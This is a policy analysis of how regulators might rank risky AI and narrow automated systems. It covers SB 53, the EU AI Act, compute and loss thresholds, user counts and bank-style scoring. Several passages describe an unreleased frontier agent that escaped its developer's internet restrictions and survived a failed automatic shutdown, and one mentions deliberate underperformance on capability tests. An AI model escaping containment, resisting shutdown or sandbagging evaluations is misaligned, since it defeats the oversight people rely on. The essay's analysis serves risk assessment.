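The EU postponed the high-risk rules in 2026, partly because the technical standards that companies would follow were late. Standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026. As a result, the duties for developers of general-purpose models will have applied for 28 months before the high-risk rules apply to a new benefit-fraud model. Other laws, such as data protection law, already cover such a model, however.

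### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, ten times the EU threshold. That total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the most duties, including publishing a safety framework.

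The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

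None of the large failures of narrow systems would meet this definition. Each 737 MAX crash killed more than 50 people, and CrowdStrike's update cost American companies billions of dollars, but neither involved a frontier model. Robodebt raised more than A$1 billion in unlawful debts, but through hundreds of thousands of separate decisions. Requiring a single incident also excludes harm that a popular chatbot causes gradually.

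SB 53 applies even to models that have no customers. Large developers must send the state a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The EU Act, by contrast, mostly exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market.

Under California's law, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check the disclosures, as *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains. New York and Illinois have since passed laws that also centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these laws with California's. In November, California published its next steps towards mandatory standards and oversight, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even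 stronger* (2026).

A draft federal bill from Anthropic uses almost the same limits. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

### What scientists and developers choose to track

The International AI Safety Report 2026, which governments use as a summary of the science, covers only general-purpose AI and concentrates on new risks from the most capable models. It excludes narrow systems such as trading programs and missile-warning computers. The report set this scope before weighing any evidence, so the exclusion is no reason to think narrow systems are less dangerous.

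In their own safety frameworks, AI developers instead set thresholds for particular dangerous abilities and promise stronger safeguards once a model reaches them. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's framework of the same year adds harmful manipulation and signs that a model could undermine human control. Anthropic's 2025 policy included thresholds for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use biological or chemical weapons, and for one that could do the work of a junior AI researcher.

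These thresholds are based more on specific threats than on generality. A model that excelled at biology and nothing else could cross one of them. But developers apply the frameworks to their own frontier models, so an independent laboratory's biological design tool would not go through the same tests.

OpenAI also explained that it tracked a risk only if it was plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. It defined "severe" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Requiring a risk to be instantaneous or irremediable brings speed and reversibility into the ranking, but leaves out slow harms that people could in principle repair. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in that version of the framework. It has since promised to rewrite its safety rules.

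### Computation as a measure of danger

Computation is a convenient measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and a large training run is hard to hide. But regulators can use it to judge danger only if more computation produces more capability and more capability produces more danger. In December 2026, Anthropic published information that can be used to test the first condition.

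In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, released internal data about the company's models. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), an anonymous forum user adds that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, confirmed that this total includes training after the first stage. This total is therefore roughly the quantity that SB 53 counts.

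On those figures, most of the year's Claude models were not frontier models under California's SB 53. Suppose a company releases a model with an old design that took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train, and a more capable model with a better design that took 8 × 10^25. SB 53 would require a transparency report only for the first.

The word "most" in the statement leaves room for exceptions, and a reply to the forum post points out that Anthropic's largest models may still exceed the threshold. If even one does, the company remains subject to SB 53. Kaplan also did not say that any of the models fall below the EU's lower threshold. David Sacks, a former adviser to President Trump, put leading models at about 10^27 operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). His figure and the statement could both be right if they describe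 different models.

Any fixed threshold also becomes less useful as training methods improve. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of g each year, the time until it drops from C to a threshold T is

$$t=\frac{\ln(C/T)}{\ln g}$$

If g is 4, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 in about 20 months. Regulators could lower the threshold, but they would then cover many weaker models whose developers used older methods. Sacks similarly objects that a proposed federal threshold of 10^25 could burden smaller companies.

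Some people in the industry would rather measure the model itself than the resources used to train it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, with a lower loss meaning better predictions. Each company would promise not to go below a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

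Kaplan welcomed the idea but pointed out that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems and act as an assistant. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, according to Radar Digital. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 and GPT-4.5 scored 137, although GPT-4.5 had the lower loss. Limiting loss alone could also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may bring its own safety problems. Kaplan prefers to combine tests of the finished model with measures of how well it can evade monitoring and how much it contributes to AI research.

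*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) recommends that the EU use benchmark scores. The method starts by running a group of models on several tests, such as difficult science questions and programming problems. Principal component analysis, a statistical technique, then finds the weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between the models. A new model counts as having high-impact capabilities if its weighted score reaches that of a reference model. Developers can skip the full set of tests if their model does badly on an early one.

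The reference model in their example was GPT-4o, which came out in 2024 and would be a very low bar today. They recommend updating the tests and the bar every six months. They also suggest precautions against developers who deliberately make a model underperform, a problem that counting operations does not have.

Better tests would make up for computation being an imperfect guide to capability. Even then, capability alone would not determine how dangerous a model is, because that also depends on how people use it.

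### Counting users

Röttger and colleagues propose a monthly count of the people who use each general-purpose model. A company that offers a model through a website or app would count the registered users who send more than a set number of requests, and use IP addresses to estimate how many unregistered people do the same. A company that lets other software connect to a model would count its customers. Regulators would add up each model's figures from all the companies that offer it.

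They suggest requiring reports from companies with thousands of users, which they expect would cover hundreds of companies. A model's reach would count towards its systemic risk only if the model affected millions of people. That threshold is much higher than the 10,000 business users in Annex XIII, although one business user can represent thousands of employees or customers.

The count includes only people who give a model an instruction and receive a response. Röttger and colleagues exclude people who only receive automated decisions, because otherwise almost everyone on the internet would count as a user of every major model. This leaves a serious gap. If 200 officials at a benefits agency used a language model to accuse 500,000 people of owing money, the model's reach would be 200.

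Agencies could fill that gap by reporting a narrower count of people who received a decision that changed their legal rights, money, health care or freedom. This would leave out people who only saw an AI-written article. The count would be in the hundreds of thousands for the debt formula and close to zero for a spam filter.

Neither count would detect a model that only its developer uses. Anthropic's charts include three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心. The November model was clearly more capable than anything Anthropic had released, but it had no public users.

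### How regulators score banks

Financial regulators have more experience ranking institutions by the damage their failure would do. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, scores large banks in five equally weighted categories: size, interconnection, substitutability (how hard the bank would be to replace), complexity and cross-border activity. In each category, a bank's score is its share of the total for a sample of the world's largest banks, with 1% counting as 100 points.

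| Category | Hypothetical bank's share | Points | Points after 20% weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 3% | 300 | 60 |
| Interconnection | 2% | 200 | 40 |
| Substitutability | 4% | 400 | 80 |
| Complexity | 2.5% | 250 | 50 |
| Cross-border activity | 1.5% | 150 | 30 |
| Total | | | 260 |

Banks with at least 130 points count as globally important. This bank scores between 230 and 329, so it must hold extra capital equal to 1.5% of its risk-weighted assets. The score estimates how much harm the bank's failure would do, not how likely it is to fail.

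A similar score for AI suppliers could measure size by the number of decisions a system makes, instead of by a bank's assets, and interconnection by the number of other systems that act on its output. It could measure substitutability by how long customers would need to restore their service without the supplier. The measures of complexity and cross-border activity would need less change.

The formula also has weaknesses that would carry over to AI. The Basel Committee caps substitutability at 500 points, which become 100 after weighting. An irreplaceable bank that scored zero in every other category would therefore miss the 130-point threshold, unless supervisors used their judgement to add it. A similar formula for AI would likewise miss an irreplaceable warning system that served one small command post.

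Shares are also relative. If every bank gave its trading to copies of one AI agent, each bank's share could stay the same while the danger of a common failure rose sharply. To detect this, regulators would have to score the agent as well as the banks.

### Critical suppliers and market-wide switches

Under a 2023 UK law, the Treasury can designate a supplier to financial firms as a critical third party if its failure or disruption could threaten financial stability or confidence in the financial system. The Treasury must consider how important the supplier's services are, and how many and what kinds of firms rely on them. Designated suppliers must report major incidents, map the resources behind their critical services and test how they would recover.

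This regime suits correlated failures because the Treasury looks at the shared supplier instead of each customer. A designated company could provide a general-purpose model, a cloud service or a single narrow program. But the regime covers only services to finance, so nobody has to assess a supplier's combined importance to banks, hospitals and courts. The rules took effect in January 2025, and a year later a parliamentary committee complained that the Treasury had not designated any company.

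In *Agents of change*, a June 2026 speech, Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England asked whether markets need something like "circuit breakers or kill switches" to limit or stop trading if faulty AI models cause a meltdown. She raised this as a question for further work, not as a firm proposal.

Such a switch would make it less important to rank trading programs correctly in advance, because it could act on a crash no matter which programs had caused it. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, an automatic halt outside the language models prevented every crash the agents would otherwise have caused. Breeden also doubted that people could realistically approve every action an agent takes, and if they can't, automatic limits become more important.

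A switch that stopped only AI agents could make a fall in prices worse. Suppose a market has 100 buy orders and 100 sell orders, and agents placed 70 of the buy orders and 50 of the sell orders. Removing the agents would leave 30 buy orders and 50 sell orders, so prices would probably fall further. Stopping all trading would avoid that imbalance, but investors who urgently needed cash could not sell. The exchange would also need to coordinate with other exchanges, as the Flash Crash showed.

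Breeden suggested broader measures for cyberattacks and outages. Regulators could consider whether one bank should be able to take over another's basic functions, as Ukraine arranged in 2022, or whether the most important firms should have completely separate backup systems. These measures would limit the damage from a shared failure without anyone having to predict which supplier would fail.

### Five systems in four orders

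Applying several rankings to the same five systems shows how much the choice of ranking matters. The systems are a chess engine like Stockfish, a trading program like Knight's, a benefits-debt system like Robodebt, a missile-warning system like NORAD's in 1980, and an unreleased frontier agent like the one that escaped OpenAI's internet restrictions.

Ranking by generality puts the agent first and leaves the other four tied. A regulator could break the tie with a finer measure of generality, but would learn nothing useful about missiles or debts from small differences between narrow programs.

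For deployment, each system gets 0, 1 or 2 points for scale, coupling and speed:

| System | Scale | Coupling | Speed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading program | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Chess engine | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Benefits-debt system | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Unreleased agent | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Missile-warning system | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

This order is obviously flawed, because it gives the chess engine the same score as a system that sent false debts to hundreds of thousands of people and puts the missile-warning system last. Multiplying the points would not help, because the agent and the missile-warning system would both get zero for scale and therefore zero overall. Williams and Yampolskiy's scheme had a similar problem with Tay, which had a catastrophic accident risk but could do little damage.

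If the assessor counted the agent's actions instead of its customers, and the agent had performed more than 100,000, it would score 5 and move up to second.

Ranking by hazard puts the missile-warning system first, since it informs decisions about nuclear weapons. The agent comes second, although its hazard is very uncertain. It could be catastrophic if Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking is right, or modest if people can reliably contain the agent. The debt system comes third because it can bankrupt people and has contributed to deaths. The trading program comes fourth because it mostly risks a single firm's money, and the chess engine comes last because it risks a lost game.

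A route-by-route ranking starts with a threat model for each system and checks the safeguards along the way:

| System | Route to serious harm | Main safeguard | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | None beyond a lost game | None needed | None that matters |
| Trading program | A fault sends orders faster than staff can stop them | Automatic limits on orders | Knight had not connected its limit to its orders |
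| Benefits-debt system | A wrong rule turns unanswered letters into debts | Appeals and courts | Officials kept the rule for years after warnings |
| Missile-warning system | A false alarm persuades leaders to launch | Independent sensors and several levels of review | Only minutes to decide |
| Unreleased agent | It leaves its test environment and attacks or copies itself to other computers | Monitoring and shutdown | OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed |

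If the aim is to prevent the worst case, the unreleased agent should probably rank first on this evidence. Its shutdown failed when OpenAI needed it, while officers checked the 1980 missile warnings against independent sensors and rejected them. The missile-warning system ranks second because so much depends on that check. The debt system, the trading program and the chess engine follow in the same order as before.

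| System | Generality | Deployment | Hazard | Route by route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Tied 2nd | Tied 2nd | 5th | 5th |
| Trading program | Tied 2nd | 1st | 4th | 4th |
| Benefits-debt system | Tied 2nd | Tied 2nd | 3rd | 3rd |
| Missile-warning system | Tied 2nd | 5th | 1st | 2nd |
| Unreleased agent | 1st | 4th | 2nd | 1st |

The first two places in the last column are debatable. They would swap if OpenAI showed that its new safeguards reliably stop an agent, or if a military removed the independent sensors. Someone who cared most about how often harm occurs would put the debt system first, because its errors affected people every week.

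Ranking by generality does not separate four very different systems. Ranking by deployment leaves out what a system controls, and ranking by hazard leaves out whether anyone can stop a mistake. Examining routes uses the most information, but it takes expert time and covers only the routes someone has thought of. Missed routes are a small problem for the debt system, which can do very few things, but a large one for the agent. Generality is useful as a warning that the list of routes is probably incomplete.

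Existing laws rank the five systems in yet another order. The agent is the only one that both the EU Act and SB 53 single out for its capability, although the EU's rules mostly apply once it goes on the market. The debt system may be too simple to count as AI, and the missile-warning system is military. The trading program falls under financial rules, which in the EU already require a firm that uses one to be able to cancel all its outstanding orders immediately. Neither law gives the chess engine any priority, which is the only result that almost every method shares.

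### What a broader ranking would cost

Adding a deployment criterion to the law could distract from the worst cases. Röttger and colleagues warn that a criterion based only on reach would cover weaker models, burden more companies and strain regulators, who would need expertise in social harms as well as in dangerous capabilities.

Suppose an AI regulator has 40 reviewers who each work 220 days a year, or 8,800 reviewer-days. Reviewing 20 frontier models at 300 reviewer-days each takes 6,000. If a new law added 300 widely used systems that each needed 20 reviewer-days, the total would rise to 12,000. The regulator would have to cut its time on each frontier model from 300 reviewer-days to 140 to review all the added systems.

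Screening would reduce that burden. If reviewers spent one day on each of the 300 systems and then fully reviewed the most worrying 30, the extra work would take 900 days, and the regulator could keep its full reviews of frontier models. But reviewers would miss some cases, since one day might not be enough to find a fault like Knight's unused code. Screening works best if it starts with things an inspector can check quickly, such as whether anyone has to approve a decision before it takes effect.

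Overlap with other regulators is a stronger objection for trading programs and aircraft than for frontier agents. Financial supervisors already knew about Citigroup's weak controls, and aviation authorities had approved the 737 MAX. Another agency could have asked the same questions and received the same answers. The EU Act avoids some duplication by generally having national financial supervisors oversee the high-risk systems that banks and insurers use in their financial services.

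A new agency would add more by looking for failures that cross sectors. A banking regulator can discover that ten banks use the same model, and a health regulator can discover that 50 hospitals do, but neither has a reason to combine the figures. The agency could combine them and leave detailed inspections to specialists. It could also take on systems with no effective regulator, such as Robodebt.

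The information for such a ranking is spread across many organisations. A developer can count requests to its model but usually cannot see whether a customer's software turns an answer into a payment, a diagnosis or a deleted file. If the developer publishes the model's weights, it may not know who is using them. Röttger and colleagues reject public substitutes such as downloads and search traffic because they do not show how many people use a model. They also reject surveys because most people do not know which version of a model they are using.

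The reverse is true of an unreleased agent, whose only user is its developer. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that outsiders cannot see what happens inside AI companies. Anthropic proposes to publish how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power. It also plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal systems. These measures reveal much more about such an agent than a count of customers does, but they depend on the company's cooperation unless a law requires them.

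The organisations that deploy narrow systems may be no more forthcoming. Michigan's agency collected more in penalties as its false accusations increased, and Australian officials deceived the Ombudsman. A regulator that relied on a questionnaire could therefore rank the most dishonest agency as the safest. The EU's high-risk rules will require organisations to keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months, so inspectors will be able to check the answers against them. Inspectors could also ask staff to shut the system down during a test and time them.
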